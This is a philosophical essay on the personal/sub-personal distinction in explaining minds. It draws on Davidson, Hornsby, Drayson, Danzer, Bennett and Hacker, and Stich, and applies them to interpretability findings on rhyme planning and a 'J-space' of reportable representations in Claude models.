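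Davidson's and Hornsby's positions differ on what a mechanistic finding could add once researchers had established in some other way that a language model planned a rhyme. Davidson could accept that the plan was a particular event in the computer and that the finding might help to identify it. On Hornsby's view, no event in the computer would be the plan, and researchers could find only the conditions that made the planning possible.

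### Objections from psychology and biology

Functionalists define belief by its typical causes and effects. Fodor, who gave a computational account of belief, saw no need to include rational norms in the definition. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore criticize an "interpretivist" outlook that Dennett described in 1987 as an emerging consensus. On this view, talk of beliefs is irreducible and practically indispensable, but strictly speaking there are no beliefs. Hornsby accepts only part of this view. She thinks that people really have beliefs, so she can't answer functionalism by treating belief as just a useful way of talking.

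Everyday explanation also seems to depend less on rationality than the first premise requires. Rey (2007) points out that we cite attitudes to explain systematic fallacies and actions that people don't do for reasons. For example, we can correctly explain a gambler's bet on red by saying he thinks red is due after a run of black, even though his thinking is fallacious. But Davidson claimed only that thinkers must be largely rational, and the gambler presumably reasons well enough about how to place a bet and what he would do with the money. Wedgwood (2007), in *Normativism defended*, adds that having a concept requires a disposition to reason properly with it, and that something can interfere with a disposition. Someone can therefore have a concept and sometimes reason badly with it, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall if it is wrapped in foam.

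These replies make irrationality compatible with the first premise, but they don't show that the premise is true. Rey proposes instead that the apparent norms are only connections between concepts. Perhaps nothing counts as believing that Tahiti is east of Honolulu unless it tends to go with believing that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. That would be a fact about what such beliefs are, not about what anyone ought to believe, and a mechanism with two states that reliably cause each other could satisfy it. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the autonomy reading, because examples like Davidson's show only that beliefs mostly cohere, and a causal mechanism can produce coherence. A defender needs to add that a thinker also treats incoherence as a mistake to correct. McDowell tries to add this by emphasizing self-criticism, although one could ask whether self-correction is also just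 a complicated disposition.

Macdonald uses biology to question the second premise. A heart that doesn't pump is failing to do what hearts are supposed to do, so biologists already work with a kind of norm. On the account he draws on, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that helped their bearers reproduce. Two physically identical parts can therefore have different functions if they have different histories. He counts behavioural reinforcement as another form of selection, and one could extend the idea to neural network training. If training preserved the "rabbit" feature partly because it helped to produce rhymes, then helping to produce rhymes might be its function, and the feature could malfunction.

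McDowell would probably answer, as Macdonald expects, that this is the wrong kind of norm, because a failing heart isn't being unreasonable. That is true, so the second premise survives if it is about rational standards in particular. But its defender must then explain why selection and learning couldn't produce a creature to which rational standards apply out of parts to which only biological standards apply. McDowell's remarks about maturation suggest that something like this happens to every child.

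### Whether this is still Dennett's distinction

Drayson objects that defenders of the autonomy reading replace Dennett's distinction with Sellars's. She argues that Dennett left open whether psychological explanation is essentially normative and how the two levels relate, whereas these defenders define the terms in a way that settles both questions. They also restrict the personal level to explanations that give reasons and use "sub-personal" for explanations that aren't psychological at all.

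Hornsby openly ties the terms to a theory. She says that such a distinction is "typically rooted in doctrine" and stops being useful when people detach it from that doctrine. She can also quote Dennett's remark that only personal-level explanations proceed in terms of an actor's "needs, desires, intentions and beliefs", so her reading has a basis in his 1969 book. But the book also ties a person's real reason to an inner event, which fits badly with a strict separation, and Drayson seems right that the emphasis on norms comes mostly from elsewhere. This affects who can claim Dennett's authority, but not whether the argument is sound.

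Pain raises a different problem, because Ana doesn't feel it for a reason and nobody could criticize the feeling as badly supported. If personal-level explanation is explanation by reasons, then pain, Dennett's own example, seems to fall outside it. Hornsby concedes that pain couldn't introduce the personal level by itself. She replies that we see people from a single point of view, as beings who both feel and reason, and that from this point of view, dropping the pan is an understandable thing for Ana to do when something hurts. The compulsion Ana feels to let go is not the necessity of a natural law.

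Elton goes further and holds that consciousness depends on capacities that can be understood only at the personal level. He thinks that some non-human animals, and perhaps all of them, lack these capacities. That is hard to accept, since a dog with a burnt paw certainly seems to be in pain. Hornsby can avoid this conclusion because she allows for a broader distinction between whole animals and their parts, with persons as a special case. Even so, rationality can't be what all personal-level explanations have in common. The argument about plans doesn't need it to be, because a person can have good or bad reasons for a plan, unlike a pain.

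### The verdict on the couplet experiment

On this view, the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns what enables the model to write rhyming couplets. Davidson allowed that "even ends and strategies" may be represented in a system to which we can't yet attribute any ends or strategies. So he could accept that the feature represents "rabbit" but deny that anyone has shown that the model intended to write that word.

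More detail of the same kind wouldn't change this. Davidson imagines an engineer who builds a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person. She might know everything about its physics and biology yet have no idea what it thinks. Researchers who had traced every feature in the model would be in the same position.

A complete account of the mechanism would, however, let researchers predict the model's reply to any prompt. They could then ask whether those replies made sense as the work of something with plans. A defender of autonomy can accept this, because interpreting the replies would still require standards of good reasoning that the account doesn't contain. On this view, mechanistic research can help answer whether a model has plans, but only through what it shows about the model's behavior.

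The evidence for a plan would be a pattern of behaviour that makes sense in terms of reasons. Suppose a user tells the model, halfway through the second line, that the poem mustn't mention rabbits. The model switches to "habit" and rewrites the middle of the line to fit. Asked why it had written "starving", it explains that the word was preparing for the rabbit. It also notices and fixes its own lines when they don't rhyme, unless the user has asked for free verse. Any one of these responses would be weak evidence, but together they would begin to look like the behaviour of something that has an aim and adjusts to keep it. The original experiment provides little such evidence, because its designers set out to trace causes.

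When "green" is injected, the two kinds of explanation account for different parts of the line. A poet who wants a rhyme for "light" has no reason to end on "green", so we explain that ending by the intervention, much as we might explain a person's strange remark by a drug. But we can still partly understand the rest of the line as the work of a writer heading for "green". Some philosophers doubt that behavior alone could ever justify explaining by reasons, since a machine that only looked up stored replies might behave the same way.

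### Whether the subject has to be alive

Davidson saw no objection in principle to a thinking machine. He wrote that if he found out that Dennett was made of silicon chips, he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. But he did require a thinker to have a rich set of attitudes. In 1990 he argued that a chess computer doesn't want to win unless it has some grasp of winning in general and other desires that might compete with this one. A general-purpose language model comes much closer to meeting this condition than the chess programs of that time, since it can discuss games, defeat and poetry at length, though it is harder to say whether it wants anything.

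Davidson also required a history of contact with the world. He imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical double of himself. He held that the double would have no thoughts, because it had never learned anything from such contact. For the same reason, a computer that prints "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range may mean nothing by it. He was thinking of machines whose programmers had supplied the links between words. His essays don't consider language models, which acquire those links in training, largely from text by people who have encountered dogs. He did allow that one can know a person by correspondence alone, which suggests that written contact sometimes counts.

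He would still have wanted more evidence than the text. He objected to Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine, because the judge can't observe what the machine's words respond to. An interpreter needs to watch the machine deal with objects that both of them can perceive, and someone reading a couplet about a rabbit on a screen can't do that.

Hornsby is less open to the idea that a machine could have beliefs. She writes that it is as if her word processor believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but "it doesn't really believe anything". She describes personal-level powers as part of our endowment as sentient and rational animals. McDowell also connects human reason with the potential of a normal human organism, although he does so to show that reason is natural, not to exclude machines. Neither remark follows from the argument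 about rational norms. That argument requires a subject whose conduct makes sense in the light of reasons, and anyone who thinks that only an animal could be such a subject needs a separate argument.

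## Drayson's view, on which the levels differ as whole and part

Zoe Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that personal and sub-personal explanations are both psychological, whereas Hornsby and McDowell hold that an explanation that leaves out reasons is no longer about the mind. On Drayson's whole-part reading, personal explanations ascribe psychological predicates to a whole person, and sub-personal explanations ascribe them to the person's parts. Drayson combines this reading with a claim about what each kind of explanation explains, and that claim is harder to defend.

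### Events and capacities

Suppose a child throws a stone at a window and breaks it. We can explain why the window broke at noon by citing the throw. Drayson calls this a horizontal explanation, which accounts for a particular, dated event by citing earlier events, usually its causes. We can explain why the glass shattered, when a plastic sheet would have bent, by citing the molecular structure of glass. This is a vertical explanation, which accounts for a feature of a thing, typically a capacity or disposition, by citing features of its parts. The names come from diagrams in which time runs from left to right and small things sit below the larger things they make up.

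Drayson applies this contrast to psychology as follows:

- A personal explanation is horizontal. It accounts for something a person did by citing earlier mental events of the whole person, as when we say that Ana ended her line on "night" because she had settled on that word beforehand.
- A sub-personal explanation is vertical. It accounts for a psychological capacity of the person by citing parts of the person, and it describes those parts in psychological terms. An account of how Ana is able to find rhymes might mention one part that stores the sounds of words and another that compares them.

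A description of Ana's brain purely in terms of firing rates is neither of these.

The distinction also doesn't commit anyone to a view about what exists. Drayson draws it between accounts, and an account of either form can be false. The philosopher John Bickle, for example, regards sub-personal psychology as a tool that neuroscientists can use to work out where to look and then discard. Someone can explain Ana's toast in both ways without deciding whether her plan is a state inside her, let alone which state it is.

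Followers of Wittgenstein and Ryle would have said that a vertical explanation couldn't be psychological, because talk of brain cells changes the subject and only a whole person calculates or remembers. Drayson thinks psychologists escaped this dilemma by adopting functional analysis.

### Taking working memory apart

Functional analysis explains a complex capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of interacting parts. These can be broken down in turn, until mechanical or biological laws are enough to explain what the smallest parts do. Engineers can analyse a car's fuel-injection system this way, and biologists can analyse a cow's digestion. The psychologists J. A. Deutsch and Fred Attneave brought the method into psychology around 1960. It let them say what a part of the mind does before anyone knew which cells do it.

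Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory is a good example. Ana uses working memory to hold numbers in mind while she adds 47 and 38 in her head. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) describe the model's origins in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*. In the early 1970s Baddeley and Hitch had people reason, try to understand a text or learn lists while irrelevant material filled their short-term memory. The full load made performance moderately worse, and a smaller load did little or no harm. They concluded that short-term storage is only one part of working memory. One component, now called the phonological loop, rehearses speech sounds. Another, the central executive, coordinates the other components and has a limited capacity for tasks that demand attention. A later version of the model adds an episodic buffer, which combines information from different sources.

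On this analysis, Ana's loop holds the numbers and partial results while her executive directs the steps. Experiments support this division. Sums that require carrying, as Ana's does, place heavier demands on both the executive and the loop.

The loop itself has parts. Its contents fade quickly unless silent speech refreshes them. People who have to keep saying something irrelevant find it harder to judge whether words rhyme, but not whether they sound alike, so psychologists distinguish an "inner voice" from an "inner ear". Hitch and colleagues also describe an artificial neural network that simulates how the loop keeps items in order. The items compete for each place in the sequence, and the most active one takes it. The network reproduces typical features of human recall, including mistakes about order. At this level, it is enough to say that some units become more active and suppress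 others, without saying that any part remembers anything.

Psychologists have made less progress with the central executive. Hitch and colleagues list planning, coordinating, switching and monitoring among its functions. They concede that the original proposal could be accused of merely labelling a homunculus, a little man in the head who does the thinking. They later adopted a model in which well-learned routines compete automatically and a supervisory system intervenes only when that fails, for instance in an unfamiliar situation. This model gives the homunculus less to do but doesn't eliminate it. Robert Logie has suggested replacing the executive with many processors that need no central control. Hitch and colleagues think this is premature, because it is far from clear how such processors would do everything the executive is supposed to.

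### Whether it makes sense to say that a part thinks

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think much of this language is confused. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they accuse neuroscientists of a mereological fallacy, which means ascribing to parts what one can intelligibly ascribe only to the whole. They argue that Ana thinks and decides and her brain does neither, just as an aeroplane flies and its engines do not.

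Bennett and Hacker's point differs from Hornsby's, because a predicate can apply only to the whole and still have a mechanical explanation. Only the whole clock keeps time, for example, but keeping time is a wholly mechanical process. They also accept that some psychological predicates apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. They object to applying words such as "believes" to parts because we use those words on the basis of behaviour. If a toddler sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look for it, we can say she thinks it is there. A part of a brain can't go and look, or look puzzled when there is no cat, so nothing it does could count as believing that the cat is under the sofa.

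Dennett replied that it is a surprising empirical discovery that parts of our brains do things very like guessing and deciding. He thought the likeness was close enough to justify stretching the ordinary words, so that a part of the brain can "sort of" believe something, much as a young child sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Drayson points out that even Wittgenstein allowed psychological predicates for whatever behaves like a human being. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can at least say that Daddy is a doctor and point to his office. They add that a brain resembles an ocean at least as much as its processes resemble believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

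Psychologists extend these words to parts because doing so helps them make predictions. The joke about oceans leaves this out, since nobody can predict what a brain will do from the fact that it is wrinkled like the sea. But if the phonological loop rehearses sounds by silent speech, making people say something else should interfere with their memory, and it does. So Dennett's reply succeeds when researchers have given a word a definite meaning for parts and can test whether it applies. Bennett and Hacker could accept this, because they say that neuroscientists are free to introduce new concepts. Their criticism still applies to anyone who redefines a word and then draws conclusions from its old meaning. For example, if "the loop rehearses" means only that it refreshes fading traces, it doesn't follow that the loop is trying to remember something.

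A separate dispute is whether the brain is part of the person at all. The philosopher John Searle objects that it is part of the person's body, and *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) expresses a similar doubt. Bennett and Hacker reply that a human brain is part of a human being just as a dog's brain is part of a dog. If they are wrong, they may need another name for the fallacy, but their argument about behaviour would be unaffected, because a brain can't look under the sofa whether or not it is part of a person.

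### The regress of little men

If we explain Ana's ability to plan by saying that there is a planner inside her, we then have to explain how the inner planner plans. If the answer is another planner inside the first, the explanation never ends. Ryle raised this problem in 1949, and it was one reason the behaviourist B. F. Skinner distrusted psychological descriptions of inner parts. Drayson separates this regress from the mereological fallacy, which concerns the correct use of words. The regress concerns whether an explanation explains anything, so saying that a part of Ana plans might make perfect sense and still fail to explain how she does it.

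Attneave answered in 1961 that a regress follows only if we make the homunculus do everything. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes him as saying that there could even be a series of homunculi, one inside another, provided that each had some functions that the next one in lacked. Dennett applied the idea to programming. To get a computer to understand questions in English, a programmer can start with homunculi that recognize questions, tell subjects from predicates and ignore irrelevant readings, and end with ones that only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. The philosopher William Lycan compared the result to a team whose members are more specialized and less talented than the person they make up.

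Nizami thinks this fails because a homunculus is by definition as capable as whatever contains it. But Attneave and Dennett were proposing less capable homunculi, so Nizami is assuming what he needs to show. His better objection, which he shares with the philosopher Joseph Margolis, is that even a homunculus that only picks the larger of two numbers is choosing something, and seems to need some grasp of numbers. Margolis argued that however simple we make the homunculi, we go on describing them in terms of purposes and information, and that nobody knows how to reduce such descriptions to ones that don't use those terms.

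An electronic comparator is a circuit whose output voltage goes up when one input is higher than the other. We can say that it picks the larger number, but we can predict its output just as well by describing the voltages, without the word "picks". It needs no smaller chooser inside it, so the regress stops. Margolis still has a point, because this doesn't explain how the voltages come to stand for numbers, or how a person made of such parts could think about numbers. Attneave, Dennett and Lycan have shown how to avoid an infinite series of homunculi, but we need a further theory to explain how anything comes to have thoughts.

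Their reply also protects only analyses that someone has actually carried down to simple parts. The phonological loop nearly meets this condition, but the central executive does not, especially when planning is one of its supposed functions. According to *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, many psychologists had come to agree by about 2000 that a single inner controller may explain what a person controls but not how. They preferred to split the controller into more basic functions.

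Dennett thought that a working program guarantees success, because a program that runs can't depend on a homunculus that nobody has built. Neither can a language model, since every step it takes is arithmetic. But Dennett had in mind programmers who design a system by dividing up its task, so that their program is also their theory of how the task gets done. Nobody designed the way Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets, so an explanation of the model can rely on homunculi even though the model contains none. A researcher who says only that it produces rhymes because it has a rhyme-planning circuit has explained very little. Lindsey and colleagues explained more by tracing how features activate one another and promote particular words, and their account doesn't require any component to plan.

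### Danzer's counterexamples

Danzer accepts much of Drayson's approach but argues in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* that the contrast between horizontal and vertical explanation doesn't belong in it. Suppose Paul can reliably identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This is surely a personal explanation, since it uses only what Paul knows. But it explains an ability rather than an event, and Paul has the knowledge at the same time as the ability. Drayson could reply that Paul must have learned about bats earlier. He presumably did, but the explanation doesn't include that and seems complete without it.

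The definition of sub-personal explanation has the opposite problem. Relevance theory, developed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, explains how a hearer's mind arrives at an accurate representation of what a speaker said. It describes processes in systems that analyse speech and work out what other people are thinking. These processes are events in parts of the hearer, and so is the event they lead to. The explanation is therefore horizontal, which by Drayson's definitions makes it neither sub-personal nor personal, a result Danzer calls unacceptable.

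Drayson might answer that the series of events belongs to a larger, vertical explanation of how people can understand speech. That is often true, but a psychologist might only want to know why one hearer's speech system produced the wrong word on one occasion. She would explain the error by earlier events in that system, without trying to explain any general capacity, and her explanation would still be sub-personal in any useful sense.

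The couplet experiment is a further counterexample. Lindsey and colleagues cited earlier activity inside the model to explain why it wrote "rabbit" at the end of one particular line. This is a horizontal explanation, so Drayson's definition would exclude it, even though it looks like a clear case of sub-personal explanation. Their injections of "rabbit" and "green" come closer to what she had in mind, since those results bear on how the model can, in general, steer a line towards an ending.

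If we drop the horizontal-vertical contrast, we can classify an explanation by the statements it contains. Danzer proposes that an explanation is personal-level if what it explains and what it cites are both at the personal level, and sub-personal if both are sub-personal. Other explanations are mixed. "Ana lost track of the sum because the noise disrupted her phonological loop" is mixed because it explains something about Ana by something about a part of her. A claim that a model planned its rhyme because certain features were active at the newline would also be mixed. This classification improves on Drayson's because the interface problem arises in mixed explanations.

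Drayson counts a statement as sub-personal if it ascribes a psychological predicate to a part of a person. Danzer objects that this excludes neuroscience written without psychological terms, which most philosophers consider a clear example of the sub-personal. One could widen the test to cover any predicate that applies to a part, but "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" would still be a problem because its subject is Paul. Other statements are, at least grammatically, about neither a whole person nor a part. For example, the subject of "Paul's belief that the beer had run out made him want revenge" is a belief.

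Danzer therefore sorts statements by what they are openly about. A personal-level statement is openly about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and a sub-personal statement is openly about a person's parts or internal organization. "Openly" is needed because some functionalists think that statements about beliefs turn out, on analysis, to be about internal organization. Even if they are right, someone can understand the word "belief" without seeing this, so both sides can sort the statements the same way before arguing about how the levels are related.

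In this version, the two levels still differ in subject matter, with personal explanations about the whole and sub-personal ones about its parts, but grammar is no longer a reliable test of the difference. Drayson's main point also still holds, since some sub-personal explanations describe parts in psychological terms and others don't. "The loop rehearses the number" and "these neurons fire faster" are both sub-personal, but only the first uses a psychological predicate.

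### From a circuit that plans to a model that plans

On the whole-part reading, "a circuit in the model plans the rhyme" can be a good sub-personal statement, provided that researchers define "plans" for circuits. Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires both forward and backward planning, would be enough. The carrot couplet seems to meet both conditions, since the "rabbit" features influenced the middle of the line as well as its end. The researchers can also describe in simpler terms how this works, so they avoid the regress. Their statement then helps explain how the whole model can write second lines that lead up to a rhyme.

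But it doesn't follow that the model planned the rhyme. A company's legal department might plan a lawsuit against a supplier, down to the date of filing, when the directors have never heard of the idea and would reject it if they had. The department then has a plan to sue, but the company doesn't. A company can also have a plan that the departments working on it don't have. The directors might decide to open a branch in Leeds, and the property department might plan to rent a building and the personnel department to hire twelve people, without either being told what the building or the staff are for.

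The couplet experiment contains a similar case. At the newline, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active as candidate endings. If the model planned every ending that some part of it prepared, then it planned to end the same line on two different words, and someone who intended that would be confused. A person in a similar position would more naturally say that she had two rhymes in mind and hadn't yet chosen between them. So part of the model could have been preparing for "habit" without the model planning to end on it.

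Some predicates carry over from part to whole. If Ana's hand is touching the wall, then Ana is touching the wall. The legal department's lawsuit suggests that "plans" does not generally carry over in this way, so a model may not be planning just because one of its circuits is. In the lawsuit example, some connection is missing between the department's plan and what the company as a whole has decided to do. An argument from the circuit to the model needs a premise that identifies the corresponding connection in a language model. Drayson's account allows for such a premise but doesn't provide one. Hornsby would reject any premise on which the model's planning consists in the circuit's activity.

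Bennett and Hacker would reject the conclusion for a different reason. They hold that computers don't literally remember or calculate, because calculating requires grasping concepts and following rules that one knows. A slide rule gives the right answer without anything in it calculating. They say that ascribing psychological properties to computers is a mistake, but not a mereological one, since the computer is a whole and not a part. The whole-part reading doesn't settle whether they are right. On that reading, "the model planned the rhyme" ascribes planning to the right sort of subject for a personal-level explanation, but a language model might still fail to meet the conditions for planning.

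The whole-part reading also limits what a negative result can show. Ana adds 47 and 38, though no single part of her does. Similarly, a model could plan a rhyme without containing any single part that counts as a planner. Jacopin found almost no early control of the rhyme in four small models, which is evidence that they lacked the mechanism he was testing for. To conclude that they had no plan, one would also have to assume that a model can plan a rhyme only through such a mechanism.

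## Why two kinds of explanation need not mean two kinds of mental state

We can explain Ana's toast by citing her plan or by citing activity in her brain, but it doesn't follow that she has two states, a personal one and a sub-personal one. Many philosophers now write as if it did, and they apply the labels to events, processes, contents and mechanisms as well, which Drayson thinks is a mistake. Two kinds of explanation might refer to two kinds of state, to one kind, or to no inner states at all, and we need a further claim about the mind to settle which.

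### Explanations that refer to no inner state

"Ana weighs 60 kilos" relates her to a number, but the number isn't something inside her. The philosopher Helen Steward thinks belief is similar. When we say that Ana believes the last train leaves at eleven, we relate her to a proposition, which is abstract, and we don't commit ourselves to an item in her head. Timothy Williamson puts the point as "Subjects are in mental states, not vice versa". If they are right, Ana's belief can explain why she left a party at half past ten even though no part of her is the belief.

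Sub-personal explanations also need not posit inner states. Bickle regards these explanations as disposable tools, so he needn't believe in anything they mention. Someone who takes them literally may only have to believe in parts and what the parts do. A functional analysis of Ana's memory can assign storage to one component and retrieval to another without listing the states either goes through. Psychologists usually add such states along with a computational theory, on which the components work by manipulating representations.

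### One belief described twice

Suppose both explanations refer to inner states. Ana left early because she wanted to catch the last train and believed that it left at eleven. A psychologist might say that a memory system stored a representation with the content "the last train leaves at eleven", and that another system retrieved it and used it to compute when she should go. Is that representation a second state, in addition to Ana's belief?

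Lycan and Fodor would deny that two kinds of explanation require two kinds of mental state. For Lycan, to be in a mental state is to have an internal department in a certain condition, which he defines by the department's job. Fodor wrote that having a propositional attitude is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". On his view, Ana believes that the train leaves at eleven if her mind uses a representation with that content in the way it uses beliefs. If her mind used the same representation as a goal, she would want the train to leave at eleven.

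On both views, Ana's belief consists in her having the stored representation and using it in the right way, not in the representation alone. Similarly, if Ana has a broken wrist, that fact about her consists in the state of one of her bones. There is only one fracture, whether a doctor writes "Ana has a broken wrist" or "the radius is broken", and on these views there is only one belief.

Ana's belief must then be both a personal state and a sub-personal one, so the labels no longer distinguish two kinds of state. Drayson is troubled that philosophers who accept this kind of identity claim still contrast personal states with sub-personal ones.

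Drayson's argument works better against Lycan than against Fodor. As she notes, Fodor was neutral about whether particular attitudes are identical to particular computational states or only supervene on them. Supervenience is weaker than identity, since it requires only that the attitudes can't differ unless the computational states do. The average age of the people in a room, for example, can't change unless someone ages, enters or leaves, but the average isn't any of those people. If beliefs only supervene on computational states, Ana could have both a personal state and a sub-personal state. So Drayson has shown that two kinds of explanation don't by themselves give us two kinds of state, but she hasn't shown that there is only one kind.

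### Stich's beliefs and subdoxastic states

Most computational states are not beliefs, even if every belief is a computational state. As psychologists divide a capacity into simpler and simpler ones, they describe states that don't match anything a person would say she thinks. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called these states, which carry information and help cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves, subdoxastic.

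For example, an English speaker can tell at once that "Has the train left?" is grammatical and "Has left the train the?" is not, but she may have no idea how she can tell. Stich thinks it plausible that she relies on stored information about the rules of English.

Another example comes from early vision. Bela Julesz made random patterns of black and white dots on a 100-by-100 grid and showed one copy to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the mismatch between the two images, yet people could report only that some dots looked nearer.

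Stich thought that two marks distinguish beliefs from such states:

- **Conscious access.** A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so if asked, and can become conscious of it. Stich allows that some mechanism might block a particular belief from awareness, as psychoanalysts propose. But he thinks we would be reluctant to recognize a whole category of beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness.
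- **Inferential integration.** Almost any belief can combine with others to produce new ones, which Stich expresses by calling beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". If Ana sees Ben still dancing at midnight, she can infer from her belief about the train that he will need a taxi. A stored rule of grammar doesn't work like this. A linguist might tell Ana that a certain theory is false if English has a certain rule. She could follow that rule in every sentence she speaks and still be unable to conclude that the theory is false.

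A state can have one mark of belief without having another. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found the retouched one more attractive but couldn't say why, although some might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them. Stich contrasts this with asking a woman her mother's maiden name, which brings to mind a belief she already had. A question about the pupils would lead the men to form a new belief. He denies that their original state was a belief, because it was cut off from their beliefs.

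A 2019 blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes the same combination in grammar. Someone is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true, and believes that if it is true then Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but has no tendency to infer that he is. The post uses the case to test whether integration is what matters. Stich's treatment of the pupils suggests that he would deny that this person believes the principle. Others may feel that she believes it and is just bad at drawing conclusions from it.

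### Three meanings of "sub-personal state"

According to Drayson, philosophers who write of "sub-personal states" usually mean Stich's subdoxastic states. Their usual examples are grammar and early vision, and they almost never use the term for a computational state that corresponds to a belief. Fodor reserved "sub-personal" for processing that matches nothing a person does, but Martin Davies uses it for any state that computational psychology describes, including those that underlie conscious thoughts. The tradition of McDowell and Hornsby treats sub-personal states as physiological, and so not psychological.

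Using "sub-personal" in two senses can produce bad arguments, as Drayson shows with an example from the philosopher José Bermúdez. Bermúdez describes Fodor's theory of cognition as a hypothesis about sub-personal architecture. Citing Stich, he adds that sub-personal states are insulated from conscious evaluation and self-criticism, and he concludes that Fodor's theory can't explain how we evaluate our own thinking. In the first claim, "sub-personal" has to cover all the computational states in Fodor's theory, but in the second it can cover only the subdoxastic ones. The theory also includes computational states that correspond to beliefs, and Bermúdez gives no reason to think those are insulated. To repair the argument, he would have to show that no computational state could be integrated in the way beliefs are.

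It would be the same mistake to conclude that the "rabbit" feature can't be part of a language model's plan because it is sub-personal and sub-personal states don't belong to the whole system. The feature is sub-personal in the sense that it appears in an explanation that cites the model's parts. But the claim that such states don't belong to the whole system is plausible only for states that are isolated from the rest of it, and experiments are needed to find out whether this feature is isolated.

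### A test inside language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) came close to asking that question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic released in July 2026. They began from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain contains many specialized processes that work separately, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. The researchers looked for a small set of representations with a similar role in Claude models. They took no position on whether the models have experiences, so the study bears on Stich's first mark only as far as access means being able to report something.

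Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model's internal activity disposes it to say. At each layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the model computes a list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. A small change to this list alters the list $f_s$ that the final layer computes at each position $s$ from $t$ onwards, and these final lists determine what the model is likely to write. The researchers measured the effect with a derivative and averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

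$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\, t,\, s \geq t}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read the activity at some point, they multiply it by this average effect and then apply the model's own last step, in which a matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that such activity tends to make the model output, now or later. Because of the averaging, the lens identifies a general readiness to output a word, not how it is used in one particular prompt.

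The lens associates each token with a direction in the model's activity. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions, usually 25 at most, the J-space. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. They tested it for five properties:

- **Report.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to name soccer as the sport it had thought of. When the researchers exchanged the soccer direction for the rugby one, it named rugby.
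- **Control by instruction.** They told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".
- **Internal reasoning.** The J-space contained intermediate steps that the model used without writing them down.
- **Flexible use.** Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials of this type, the model's top answer fitted the new word 76 times, or 101 times with a swap of double strength.
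- **Selectivity.** Some tasks used the same information without depending on the J-space.

The ability to report a state corresponds to Stich's criterion of access, while using the state in reasoning and in flexible ways corresponds to his criterion of integration. Selectivity matters because Stich's division also requires some states that lack access and integration.

The experiments on reasoning are the most detailed. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

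The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than other activity with the same content. They measured the model's representation of each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was several times larger, did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. So most of the activity that represents "spider" has little effect on the answer unless it first affects the J-space.

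### What the models do without the J-space

The clearest sign of something like a subdoxastic state comes from line lengths. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While the model did this, the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the model said "F" before the swap and "S" after it.

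The count that guides the line break therefore seems to be isolated from report and reasoning. But it is easier to access than a rule of grammar, because a question is enough to bring the line length into the J-space. In this respect it resembles the enlarged pupils in Hess's photographs. The question may have made an existing representation available or led the model to form a new one.

An experiment with Spanish texts supports the idea that a model can represent one fact twice. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so some other representation of the language must have guided its writing. If so, Stich's division applies to representations rather than to pieces of information, because a model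 can hold the same information in an accessible state and an isolated one at the same time.

In a broader test, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a passage, judge whether a review was positive and recognize grammatical sentences. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. It did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets. It did better on school mathematics when it could write out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep in the J-space.

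The boundary doesn't fall neatly between thinking and routine. Anthropic says that models recall simple facts without the J-space, but scores on a standard set of trivia questions fell as much as scores on translation. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

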